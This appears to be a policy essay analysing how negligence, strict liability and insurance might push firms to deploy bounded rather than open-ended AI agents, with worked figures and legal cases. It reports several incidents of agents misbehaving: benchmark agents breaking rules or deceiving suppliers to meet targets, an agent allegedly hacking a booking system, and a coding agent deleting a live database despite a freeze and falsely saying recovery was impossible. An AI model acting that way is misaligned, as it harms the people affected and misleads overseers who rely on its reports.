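# Liability and insurance as incentives to deploy bounded AI agents

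## Bounded and open-ended agents, and the claim that liability favours the bounded kind

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built on a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps, choosing its actions as it goes and carrying them out through tools such as email, a web browser or a company database. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, acknowledges that there is no generally agreed definition. Its working description is systems that plan, decide and act with some independence to achieve a user-defined goal. The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* adds that agents may perceive and act in physical as well as virtual surroundings.

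An AI agent can do damage directly, for example by paying the wrong account, deleting records or switching off a machine. Tort law determines who pays for such damage, and liability insurance spreads the cost. Some writers on AI policy hope that damages and premiums will also make the riskier kinds of agent expensive enough that firms choose safer ones without a regulator ordering them to. One version of this idea distinguishes agents by whether the goal a firm gives them has an end.

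### Three limits: goal, permissions, supervision

A bounded agent has a goal with a stopping condition, or with a limit on effort, time or effect, so that beyond some point it gains nothing by continuing. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human power to override AI systems, describes such an agent as one whose drive to optimise fades once it meets a threshold. An open-ended agent is told to get as much of something as it can, or to pursue a broad aim with no end point.

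A supplier with 200 unpaid invoices can tell an agent to send up to three reminders for each one and then stop. The agent will send at most 600 messages and finish whether or not anybody has paid. The supplier could instead tell the agent to recover as much cash as possible. Under that instruction, a fourth or fortieth reminder is worth sending if it has any chance of working, and so is a threat of legal action that nobody at the firm has approved. The instruction doesn't call for any of these steps, but it doesn't rule them out either, and the agent has a reason to try something else as long as any invoice is unpaid.

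An agent needs more than a task with a clear end to be bounded. "Collect all 200 invoices in full" has an obvious end, but if one customer refuses to pay, the agent never reaches it and always has something to gain by pressing on. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar situation by putting 12 openly available models into simulated workplaces, with 97 scenarios in which an agent could finish an ordinary job only by breaking a rule. In some runs the agent received just the task. In others it was also told not to stop until the work was fully done, and the software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. That pressure raised violations of rules written in internal documents from 32.2% of runs to 43.6%, and of rules the user had stated in the instruction itself from 4.7% to 8.5%. The agents had nearly always seen the rule first. Every task had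 an end, so the increase came from the demand to reach it regardless of obstacles. The reminder agent is safer in this respect because it can reach its stopping point through its own effort, whatever the customers do.

An agent's permissions are separate from its goal. They are the accounts, tools, data and spending it is technically able to use. If the supplier gives the reminder agent the password to the supplier's bank account, the agent's goal stays bounded, but a mistake or a hijacking can empty the account. An open-ended agent that can only save draft emails will do little harm until somebody sends them.

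Human supervision is the remaining limit. IMDA describes a range from a person approving every action to a person only reviewing the record afterwards. It groups supervision with the agent's instructions under autonomy, which it distinguishes from the "action-space" that permissions define. This section needs to separate supervision from instructions because a firm can change one without changing the other. If a credit controller approves each message from the cash-recovery agent, the agent is safer but still open-ended. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as something a designer can set independently of the model's capability, so capability alone does not determine how closely an agent is supervised.

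In a case from the Singapore guidance, Dayos, a business-software company, applied these limits to an agent that handles its internal IT requests. Dayos sorted the requests into three tiers by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically check each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not touch the riskiest 10%, such as security changes. Closing a ticket is a bounded goal in every tier, but Dayos varied the supervision and permissions between tiers.

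Open-endedness is easy to confuse with two properties that *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses to grade agents: the complexity of the goals they can handle and their generality, meaning the range of roles and tasks they can take on. For example, preparing a company's annual accounts is a complex goal with a clear end, while recovering as much cash as possible is a simple goal with no end.

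### Who pays, and under which rule

When an agent does damage, its developer, deployer or user may be liable. The developer trained the model or built the agent product. The deployer put the agent to work and set its task. The user is the person operating the agent, often the deployer or one of its employees, and employers are generally liable for what employees do in the course of their work. Legal writers often say "user" where "deployer" would be more exact.

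Negligence is the default rule. The injured person has to prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, gives the example of a café owner who leaves a cellar hatch open while restocking, and a customer falls in. The owner could have foreseen the fall and shut the hatch.

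Strict liability applies regardless of how much care someone took. A dog owner who took every sensible precaution, for example, still has to pay when the dog bites. The law mostly reserves this rule for abnormally dangerous activities. According to Interface, agents with little human oversight and very open access to the outside world might qualify, while more limited ones probably would not.

Product liability falls on those who make defective products. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, distinguishes two kinds of defect that matter for AI. A maker is liable for a manufacturing flaw however careful it was, but it is generally liable for a design flaw, which every copy shares, only if it could reasonably have made the product safer. Herbosch argues that an AI system's harmful outputs usually count as design flaws because they result from training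 rather than from a faulty sensor or component. Strict product liability therefore helps victims of AI less than its name suggests. Developers also have a duty to warn about risks.

Suppose the supplier leases refrigerators that it can control remotely, and the cash-recovery agent switches one off because the shop that leases it has not paid. A caterer who keeps food there loses all of it. Under strict liability, the caterer need only show that the supplier's agent caused the loss. Under negligence, the caterer must also show that the supplier behaved unreasonably, perhaps by giving an agent that goal together with those controls. A product claim would be against the developer and would depend on whether the agent's design was unsafe. Spoiled food is property damage, but courts are often more reluctant to compensate purely financial losses, and an agent that chases invoices will cause many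 of them.

Under a liability policy, an insurer charges a premium and in return pays what the policyholder legally owes other people, up to a limit, and usually the cost of defending the claim. If the law imposes no duty to pay, the insurer has no damages to cover. Before selling a policy, the insurer decides whether to take on the risk, on what conditions and at what price, which is called underwriting. Clauses called exclusions remove particular kinds of loss from the cover. Insurance can work as an incentive because it replaces a rare, uncertain loss with a premium that the firm pays before anything has gone wrong. But a firm that no longer bears its losses may also take less care, a tendency known as moral hazard.

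### The argument and its premises

The claim that liability favours bounded agents needs four things to be true.

1. Open-ended agents cause more expected harm than bounded ones, where expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.
2. The law charges that harm to whoever chose the design.
3. That party feels the charge at the moment of choosing.
4. The extra charge is greater than the extra value of the open-ended agent.

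Several recent proposals use similar reasoning, though none focuses directly on the agent's goal. Interface suggests that if the law held the most autonomous agents to a higher standard of care, developers might favour less autonomous ones in which a user approves, say, each payment. This would limit what the agent can do without supervision. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want insurers to base premiums on measurements taken inside the model of how rigid its preferences are, how independently it operates, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. Higher premiums would then push firms towards lower-risk designs. Persistence is close to open-endedness, but it describes how an agent pursues a goal, and that goal may still have an end. Boddy and Joseph say that their approach still needs empirical validation. *Resourced Authority* (2026)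 would cap a deployer's liability at the amount of a bond while its agent stays within limits that the affected community has authorised, and leave it uncapped outside them. The community could set limits on the agent's goal, its permissions or both.

The first premise has some experimental support. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a test similar to the cash-recovery instruction. Each model got $500, a vending machine and a simulated year in which to make as much money as it could. All three deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested 12 models under pressure to hit performance targets. They broke ethical, legal or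 safety constraints in 0% to 62.8% of cases, depending on the model, and most did so in at least 25%.

This evidence is suggestive but falls short of what the premise needs. Neither test gave the same model the same job with a bounded goal, so neither isolates the effect of having no stopping point. Results also varied widely between models. Even with the instruction to keep going, the violation rates that Lee and colleagues measured for rules in documents ranged from 1.0% for one model to 89.7% for another, so a supplier worried about its agent's conduct might do better to change the model than the goal. Broken rules also do not necessarily make anyone liable for damages.

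The proposals are in tension over the second premise. In the supplier's case, the deployer wrote the open-ended instruction. But Interface would shift liability from users towards developers as autonomy rises, because users then have less control. Applied mechanically, that rule would reduce the supplier's liability because it gave its agent a more open-ended instruction. Interface warns that users might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly if they thought they would not be liable, and recommends that neither side be fully shielded. Any rule that depends on the agent's goal also assumes that a court can establish what the goal was.

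The third premise depends on what firms forecast. Herbosch assumes that a company may decline to spend more on safety if it expects claims to cost less than the precautions. A company would make the same comparison when choosing an agent's goal, so a liability that nobody in the firm has thought about will not affect the choice.

### The supplier's choice in figures

This example uses invented numbers to show how the premises fit together. A task is one run through the 200 invoices, and all amounts are in the same currency.

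| Per task | Bounded: up to three reminders, then stop | Open-ended: as much cash as possible |
|---|---:|---:|
| Value to the supplier | 50 | 80 |
| Cost of care | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of a loss to others | 1 in 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Size of that loss | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected harm | 2 | 40 |
| Supplier's net gain with no liability | 45 | 75 |
| Supplier's net gain if charged in full | 43 | 35 |

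With no liability, the supplier picks the open-ended agent and is 30 better off per task, while other people bear an expected loss of 40. If the supplier has to pay for all the expected harm, it picks the bounded agent. Care costs the same in both columns, so the supplier is choosing how much risky activity to take on, which economists of accident law treat as a separate decision from how much care to take.

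The supplier chooses the bounded agent only if it expects to pay for more than about 79% of the harm it causes. If it expects to pay for a share *s*, the open-ended agent is worth 75 − 40*s* and the bounded one 45 − 2*s*, and the two are equal when *s* is 30/38. A supplier that expects to avoid paying for a quarter of the harm, because victims don't claim or can't prove their case, still chooses the open-ended agent.

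A supplier that had misjudged the risk would not soon learn of its mistake from experience. In these figures, the open-ended agent causes a loss only a fifth as often as the bounded one. After 500 tasks, it has about an 82% chance of having caused no losses, against 37% for the bounded agent. A manager comparing their records would probably conclude, wrongly, that the open-ended agent was safer.

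The fourth premise can fail even when the law works perfectly. If the open-ended agent's value rises from 80 to 90, it again yields more than the bounded agent, 45 against 43, even with every victim paid in full. On the usual economic view this outcome is acceptable, since the agent is worth more than the harm it does. The supplier might also reduce the harm while keeping the open-ended goal. For example, it could spend another 10 per task on having a person approve the agent's more drastic steps. If this halves the chance of the large loss, the open-ended agent yields 45 after all costs at its original value of 80, which is 2 more than the bounded one.

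## Strict liability and how much autonomy a deployer grants

The supplier's two agents cost the same to run carefully but differed in the harm that remained despite that care. The two main liability rules treat this remaining harm in opposite ways. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, modeled the consequences of that difference, and writers on AI liability still argue about his model.

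### Shavell's model

Anyone who does something risky decides how carefully to do it and how much of it to do. A driver chooses whether to slow down for bends and how many miles to drive. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, called these the level of care and the level of activity, and asked which liability rule leads people to choose both well. In the simplest version of his model, the injurer and the victim are strangers, and the victim can do almost nothing to prevent the accident, as when a burst water main floods a basement. Courts make no mistakes, lawsuits cost nothing, and everyone weighs a loss by its probability.

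The notation here mostly follows a later restatement, Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*:

- *z* is the level of activity and *b(z)* the injurer's benefit from it. Each extra unit adds less benefit than the one before.
- *x* is the cost of care per unit of activity.
- *l(x)* is the expected harm per unit that remains when the injurer spends *x* on care. More care lowers it.

Society's net gain is the benefit minus the cost of care and the harm, or *b(z)* − *z*(*x* + *l(x)*). The best level of care, *x\**, minimizes *x* + *l(x)*. The injurer should then increase the activity until the benefit of one more unit, *b′(z)*, falls to *x\** + *l(x\*)*.

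Under negligence, a court asks only whether the injurer spent *x\** on care. An injurer who did so owes nothing, so he spends *x\** and then chooses *z* to maximise *b(z)* − *zx\**, stopping where *b′(z)* = *x\**. He ignores the harm that remains despite his care, so he engages in the activity too often. In Shavell's example, a careful driver goes out on a whim, although every trip puts pedestrians at some risk, because he would not be liable for hitting one.

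Under strict liability, the injurer pays *l(x)* on every unit of activity. His gain is then *b(z)* − *z*(*x* + *l(x)*), the same as society's, so he chooses the right level of care and the right amount of activity without a court having to work out either one.

Suppose that *b(z)* = 100*z* − 5*z*², so that one more unit is worth 100 − 10*z*. Care costs 10 per unit and reduces harm from 50 to 30 per unit, so it is worth taking. The injurer stops at *z* = 9 under negligence, where 100 − 10*z* = 10, and at *z* = 6 under strict liability, where 100 − 10*z* = 40.

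| | No liability | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Units of activity | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Benefit to the injurer | 500 | 495 | 420 |
| Cost of care | 0 | 90 | 60 |
| Expected harm | 500 | 270 | 180 |
| Injurer's gain after any damages | 500 | 405 | 180 |
| Society's net gain | 0 | 135 | 180 |

The three extra units under negligence bring the injurer 75 and cost him 30 in care, so he gains 45. They also do 90 of harm to other people, which leaves society 45 worse off. Switching to strict liability reduces the injurer's gain by 225, five times what society gains, because most of the 225 is compensation that victims previously did not receive. A firm could therefore fight strict liability hard even where the rule has exactly the effect Shavell wants.

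He also shows that negligence does as well as strict liability when the victim is the injurer's own customer and judges the risk correctly, because the customer adds the expected loss to the price before buying. A deployer whose agent deletes the deployer's own files is in the customer's position, with the developer as the injurer. The case for strict liability is strongest when the victim is an outsider, like the caterer whose food spoiled.

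Outsiders can also expose themselves to more or less risk, but under strict liability a careful victim who expects full compensation has no reason to reduce that exposure. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on care and harm can lead both injurers and victims to choose the right level of activity, so the choice of rule depends on whose activity it is more important to restrain. The caterer could hardly have avoided dealing with the supplier's agent, which favors strict liability in that case. Its advantage is less clear when two firms set their agents to trade with each other, because either firm could be the victim.

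### What counts as activity when an agent does the work

Shavell's model treats activity as repetition, so twice as much driving causes twice as many accidents. The closest equivalent for an agent is the number of tasks it performs. On that reading, strict liability would lead the supplier to run the agent less often, but would not directly affect the agent's goal.

Activity could also mean the number of hours an agent works without anyone approving its actions. The figures above would fit a firm that lets its agent run unattended for nine hours a day under negligence and six under strict liability. Harm per hour probably wouldn't stay constant, since an agent left alone overnight can build on its own earlier mistake, but Shavell's conclusions don't require it to be constant.

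The breadth of a goal is harder to fit in because it has no natural unit. But Shavell's later examples include choosing a substitute as well as doing less. Someone who would have to pay for every bite might keep a gentler breed of dog, and a firm that would have to pay for damage from flying debris might demolish a building without explosives. The supplier's choice between a bounded agent and an open-ended one is also a choice between substitutes. If it takes due care with either agent and negligence law requires nothing more, it picks the open-ended one, just as it would with no liability. Under strict liability it picks the bounded one. The court doesn't need to measure breadth, because the supplier weighs each agent's benefits against the damages it expects to pay.

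All of this assumes that the breadth of a goal falls outside the test of care, but nothing about a goal settles that in advance. Dari Mattiacci, in *On the Definitions of Care and Activity Level*, describes a man who can cycle home from work by a long, safe track or a short, dangerous highway. Taking the highway often could count as too much of a risky activity or as too little care. Dari Mattiacci resolves this by defining care as the precautions courts examine when they decide whether someone was negligent, and activity as the precautions they leave out. Under these definitions, strict liability adds to negligence only by covering the precautions that courts leave out.

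Shavell suggests that courts usually leave how much someone engages in an activity out of the test of care because they would have to judge what the activity was worth to that person and find out what he did on earlier occasions, when nothing went wrong. They make exceptions when the danger is great and the benefit plainly small, such as driving down an icy mountain road for no good reason. For agents, stored instructions and logs may make evidence of past conduct easier to get. Dari Mattiacci expects courts to widen the test of care as checking becomes easier, which would bring some choices of goal under the test. Courts would still find it hard to judge what an open-ended goal is worth to a business.

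Gabriel Weil, a law professor who writes on AI governance, expects courts to ask whether an AI developer carried out the usual tests, not whether it was reasonable to train and deploy a system that nobody understood well. In his 2024 essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares this to a case where a driver runs somebody over in an SUV. The court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a developer that had done the standard safety work would probably escape liability if a user got round its safeguards and ran a huge scam, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

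Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, disagrees in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He accepts that a judge would be very unlikely to let a jury find a truck driver careless for taking a longer, prettier route. But he thinks releasing a model with a large remaining risk can equally be called careless, and that this is the more natural description. He cites a Pennsylvania case in which the court said a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In an English case about a cricket ball hit out of a ground, a judge remarked that cricket should not be played there at all if it could not be played without substantial risk.

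Weil's more recent version of the argument, in a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, concerns behaviour that present science can neither predict nor prevent. Weil reasons that negligence law can't impose liability in such cases, because a court can't name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that the developer could have withheld the model. Jury instructions don't mention the economists' distinction between care and activity, and he doubts that jurors would sympathise with a company that defended itself by saying it could not control its own product. In the lawsuits he looked at, every developer argued instead that its precautions were reasonable.

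Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument about a dangerous model that a developer should never have released, but his examples cover few of the ordinary choices deployers make. The supplier's instruction to recover as much cash as possible adds a small risk to a lawful business, so in that respect it is closer to the prettier route than to the harmful drug. The supplier could also have easily changed that one sentence, so choosing its wording looks more like a matter of care than choosing the size of a car does. If courts see it that way, negligence law will already impose liability for some open-ended goals, and strict liability will add less than one would expect from Shavell's figures.

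### Treating advanced AI as abnormally dangerous

Weil thinks courts can and should extend the strict liability that already applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, to the creation of powerful, poorly understood AI systems. Henson (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* because AI's creators admit they don't know what it can do.

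Henson and Weil differ over what should accompany strict liability. Henson proposes umbrella insurance along the lines of the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 US law that caps what nuclear operators owe after an accident. Weil rejects that model for AI because he thinks a cap weakens the incentive to avoid a catastrophe, though it makes sense if the main purpose is to compensate victims.

US courts deciding what is abnormally dangerous often turn to the Restatements, summaries of the law published by the American Law Institute. The Second Restatement has them weigh six factors:

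- how likely the activity is to cause harm
- how serious the harm would be
- whether reasonable care could remove the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place where it happens
- whether its value to the community outweighs the danger

Under the Third Restatement of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous, and so subject to strict liability, if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use.

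Most of what deployers do with agents would fail the first requirement, a highly significant risk of physical harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that an Australian user asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else. That person lost a place in a class, which isn't physical harm. Food spoiling in a refrigerator does count as physical harm, but few judges would call the risk of it highly significant.

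Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities also requires that the activity not be in common use, and courts have interpreted "common" broadly. Shavell (2018), in *A Fundamental Error in the Law of Torts*, cites the Third Restatement's examples of activities that courts have found common, including operating a dam, transporting hazardous substances and displaying fireworks. Even an activity that only one company carries out can count as common if it is everywhere in the community, as electricity lines are. Shavell wants to abolish the requirement. He argues that if strict liability is worth imposing on the one person in town who does something dangerous, it is worth imposing when hundreds of people do it. He found no other country with such a restriction. Under current US law, though, an agent becomes harder to classify as abnormally dangerous as more firms use it.

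Ramakrishnan adds that courts have generally refused to apply this kind of strict liability to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. On this view, using a gun improperly is dangerous but selling one isn't. With an agent, the developer is the seller and the deployer is the user. The doctrine therefore tends to protect the developers whom Weil mainly has in mind, while most deployers do nothing that resembles blasting.

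Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is harder while standards of good practice are still forming. Calo thinks negligence liability can push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security. His forecast about strict liability is plausible under the Restatement tests, especially for everyday business agents.

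A legislature could declare certain AI systems abnormally dangerous, but it would have to say which ones. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself with models that can find weaknesses in sophisticated code or in simple code. He sees differing amounts of risk but no sharp boundary between them, and thinks drawing a line would require the same judgments as negligence. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026) would decide product by product, according to the nature of the residual risk, who can reduce it and who can insure it. AI financial advice fails Logue's test because the residual risk is that markets fall, which an adviser can't control and which affects many clients at once.

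These proposals classify models, capabilities or products, but not goals. A law that made everyone who deploys a powerful model strictly liable would cover both the supplier's reminder agent and its cash-recovery agent.

### Benefits that developers do not capture

Ramakrishnan's main economic objection to strict liability is that a firm must pay for all the harm it causes but may earn only part of the value it creates. Suppose a medical chatbot gives a plausible but wrong diagnosis and the patient dies. If the developer must pay whether or not it was at fault, it may withdraw the feature, even if other patients gain far more from it than the developer earns. He expects the same effect on many smaller decisions, such as how freely a model answers questions about safe medicine doses. A general-purpose model is especially likely to have benefits that its developer can't charge for.

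Suppose that, in the earlier example, each unit of activity also brings 30 to people who pay nothing for it. The best level of activity is then where 100 − 10*z* + 30 = 40, which gives *z* = 9. Negligence happens to produce that level, while strict liability still produces 6 and leaves society 45 worse off. With these numbers, negligence is the better rule whenever the uncaptured benefit is more than 15 per unit, half the residual harm.

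Weil anticipated a simpler form of the objection. He argues that liability slows AI down only where the expected harm starts to rival the benefits, and that society should want caution there. His argument assumes that developers' earnings and customers' willingness to pay reflect those benefits, which Ramakrishnan denies.

Another answer is to subsidise the activity and keep strict liability. The published version of Shavell's article, *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), recommends this combination in principle. In the example, a subsidy of 30 per unit would bring activity back up to 9. Ramakrishnan doubts that governments could calculate such payments for a technology with so many uses. He also points out that general support wouldn't remove a developer's incentive to suppress a particular behaviour. A subsidised developer would still have reason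 to make its model refuse to write code that could be misused.

A flat subsidy for every agent task would offset the general burden of strict liability but preserve the difference in liability between designs, so deployers would still have a reason to favour bounded agents. The subsidy would go wrong only if the benefits that deployers don't capture came mainly from open-ended agents, as they might in scientific research, where nobody knows beforehand when the work is finished.

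The objection is also weaker for many deployers than for developers. The supplier, for example, keeps nearly all the cash its agent recovers. Customers would otherwise have kept some of that cash, so the supplier's benefit may even exceed society's.

Ramakrishnan has further reasons for preferring negligence. He thinks strict liability gives a worse incentive to a firm facing losses larger than its assets, and that courts could make fault easier to prove by treating certain egregious malfunctions as evidence of it.

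### Charging the developer for residual harm

*Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (Li, Faure and Havu, 2022) would place strict liability mainly on developers and service providers rather than on deployers. It starts from Shavell's result that only the party who bears the residual harm has a reason to restrain its activity. Developers would be strictly liable for risks that were predictable when they built the system, because they know most about the design and can spread the cost through their prices. Firms that provide continuing services behind the system, such as data or cloud computing, would also be strictly liable. The "frontend operator", who decides when and how to use the system and is roughly the deployer, would normally be liable only when at fault. Frontend operators who could cause severe harm and had substantial control would be strictly liable.

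Like Interface, Li and colleagues would reduce the operator's burden as a system becomes more automated. That suits a person sitting in a self-driving car better than a deployer, because the deployer chose how much autonomy to grant. It may have no control over its agent while the agent is running, but it decided beforehand to let it run unsupervised.

*Liability for Robots*, a pair of papers by Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi, proposes a related rule called manufacturer residual liability. Operators and victims pay for accidents that their own negligence causes, and the manufacturer pays when neither was negligent. This gives manufacturers a reason to invest in safer robots. They also pass the expected cost on in the price, which should lead operators to use robots less where the use isn't worth the risk. Shavell's model has the same mechanism when the injurer sells something.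 For example, strictly liable taxi firms raise their fares to cover the cost of injuring pedestrians, and people take fewer taxis.

A price can discourage open-ended goals only if it varies with the goal. Suppose that the developer has to pay for all residual harm, that half of its customers' tasks are bounded and half open-ended, and that it can't tell them apart. With the supplier's figures, the expected harm is 2 for a bounded task and 40 for an open-ended one, so the developer adds the average, 21, to the price of each task. The supplier then gains 24 from the bounded agent and 54 from the open-ended one, and chooses the open-ended one. If every customer does the same, the surcharge rises to 40 and the gains fall to 5 and 35. Although the developer pays for all the harm, its customers still have no reason to set a narrower goal. If the supplier were directly liable instead, it would gain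 43 from the bounded agent and 35 from the open-ended one, and would choose the bounded one.

The developer could respond by charging more for open-ended use, forbidding it in the contract, or building limits into the product. Each of these would require it to know something about its customers' instructions. A court could also hold that setting the open-ended goal was negligent, and the supplier would then be liable after all. Manufacturer residual liability therefore depends on the same uncertain line between care and activity as ordinary negligence.

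### How far strict liability favours bounded agents

Even when strict liability falls on the deployer, it raises the cost of every agent that can do harm, and it favours the bounded agent only by the difference in expected harm. The supplier switches to the bounded agent because the open-ended agent is worth 30 more per task but does 38 more in expected harm. If the expected harms had been 25 for the bounded agent and 30 for the open-ended one, strict liability would have made both much more expensive but favoured the bounded agent by only 5. The supplier would have kept its open-ended agent and perhaps run it less often.

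Strict liability also rewards any reduction in expected harm, so a deployer can often lower its liability costs by restricting the agent's permissions or supervising it, without changing its goal. Strict liability would even favour an open-ended agent over a bounded one with more dangerous permissions, which is a sensible result.

A legislature that wanted a stronger incentive could impose strict liability on open-ended agents alone and leave bounded ones under negligence. If the expected harm is 30 from an open-ended agent and 25 from a bounded one, a careful deployer would then pay 30 for the open-ended agent and nothing for the bounded one, a gap six times the difference in expected harm. Firms would also have a reason to give an agent a nominal end point, such as stopping after 100,000 reminders, which would satisfy a carelessly drafted definition of "bounded" but barely limit the agent.

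Strict liability may also lead firms to give work back to people. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) warns against applying it to all AI harms. One difficulty is that human work would usually remain under negligence. Suppose a credit controller could chase the invoices for a gain of 44 after wages, and would cause expected harm of 6 without being careless. The bounded agent yields 45 and causes expected harm of 2. If the firm pays for all of the agent's harm and none of the credit controller's, it compares 43 with 44 and chooses the credit controller. Society's gain falls from 43 to 38, and the people exposed to the harm are worse off than they would have been with the agent.

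Li and colleagues say that victims of the same kind of accident should be treated the same whether or not AI was involved, but they regard this as a matter of compensation and would still let the liability rules differ. In the credit controller's case, that difference in rules distorts the choice. If the firm were strictly liable for both, it would compare 43 with 38 and use the bounded agent.

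## Negligence and the choice of an open-ended goal

Most deployers face negligence rather than strict liability, so the supplier's choice of agent depends on whether a court considers the breadth of the agent's goal when judging the supplier's care. A bounded agent earns the supplier 45 per task either way, because a careful firm doesn't pay for the small harm that remains. Suppose the supplier instead tells its agent to recover as much cash as possible and otherwise takes the usual precautions. If a court finds that instruction careless, the supplier pays the expected harm of 40 and gains only 35 per task. If the court looks only at the other precautions, the supplier pays nothing and gains 75.

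The supplier has to choose before any court has ruled. If it thinks a court would find a breach with probability *p*, the open-ended agent is worth 75 − 40*p*. That falls below 45 only when *p* is above three-quarters.

### What a claimant has to prove

Besides carelessness and causation, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care. A defendant breaches that duty by creating an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm, according to *AB 316* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI and liability.

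British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, applied these steps to a company's chatbot in an early ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Air Canada's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages plus interest and fees.

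Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the decision doesn't discuss how the airline had tested it. A misleading answer on the company's own website was enough for the tribunal to find the airline liable. A higher court might want more evidence, and a wrong answer about fares is very different from an agent choosing its own methods. But the case suggests that a deployer is unlikely to get much sympathy if it can't describe the precautions it took.

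Moffatt lost only money, which a customer can sometimes recover in negligence but a stranger usually can't. Ramakrishnan illustrates the problem with *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 New York case. Accountants carelessly prepared a report on a client, and a lender relied on it. The court refused the lender's negligence claim because the lender had no special relationship with the accountants. Ramakrishnan then imagines an agent that is told to keep an online business profitable and defrauds somebody to do it. Under the ordinary rule, a developer that carelessly released the agent would owe the victim nothing in negligence, and neither, normally, would a careless deployer.

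There are exceptions. In 2023 New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee responsible, because the bank knew or should have known that he was likely to commit fraud. Ramakrishnan uses the case to argue for a new duty on developers. The case seems to fit deployers even better, since a deployer that has already caught its agent lying to customers is in much the same position as the bank. Without such an exception, the supplier could set a reckless goal and pay nothing for a stranger's financial loss.

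### Whether a narrower goal was worth its cost

Judges and scholars often explain breach with a formula named after the American judge Learned Hand. As Herbosch summarises it, a defendant is liable only if prevention would have cost less than the expected harm. Giving the supplier's agent the bounded goal would sacrifice 30 of value per task but prevent 38 of expected harm, so keeping the open-ended goal would be negligent. At the higher value of 90 considered earlier, keeping the open-ended goal would be reasonable.

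If a court applied Hand's formula to the goal with the right figures, the supplier would choose the same agent as under strict liability. But the supplier would be the main source of evidence about what its open-ended goal was worth.

The claimant can also use the formula to point to other precautions. In the earlier example, having a person approve the agent's drastic steps cost 10 and prevented 20 of expected harm, so a supplier that omitted this would be negligent whatever the court thought of the goal. Once the supplier has added the approval step, switching to the bounded goal would cost it another 20 and prevent only 18 of expected harm, so it can reasonably keep the open-ended goal. It then gains 65 from the supervised open-ended agent and owes nothing for the remaining harm, while the bounded agent would yield 45, so negligence law makes the agent safer without changing its goal.

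A court would look at everything the deployer controlled: the instruction, including any prohibitions and anything it told the agent to do when blocked; the agent's permissions; the tests run beforehand; and the arrangements for watching the agent and stopping it. In the caterer's case, the permissions are easier to fault than the goal. A judge may hesitate to call a business careless for wanting as much of its money back as possible, but could much more easily find that an agent for chasing invoices had no need to control refrigerators.

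The deployer's knowledge also matters. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) would hold users more responsible the better able they are to make an informed decision, such as a doctor who uses a diagnostic tool knowing its error rate. Herbosch contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous car with a patient who doesn't know that the hospital is using AI. The caterer is like the patient. If the developer had warned that the agent might take drastic steps to meet an unlimited target, the supplier would find it harder to defend setting one.

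### Two deleted databases

In two well-documented incidents, coding agents deleted live databases against instructions. They give some idea of which precaution a claimant would single out.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. According to SaaStr, after nine days the agent deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin had ordered a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to live systems. SaaStr says he gave eleven warnings in capital letters against changing the code. But the agent had direct access to the live data because, unknown to Lemkin, Replit used a single database for both development and the published app.

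Afterwards the agent told him that recovery was impossible, but restoring an earlier version worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025).

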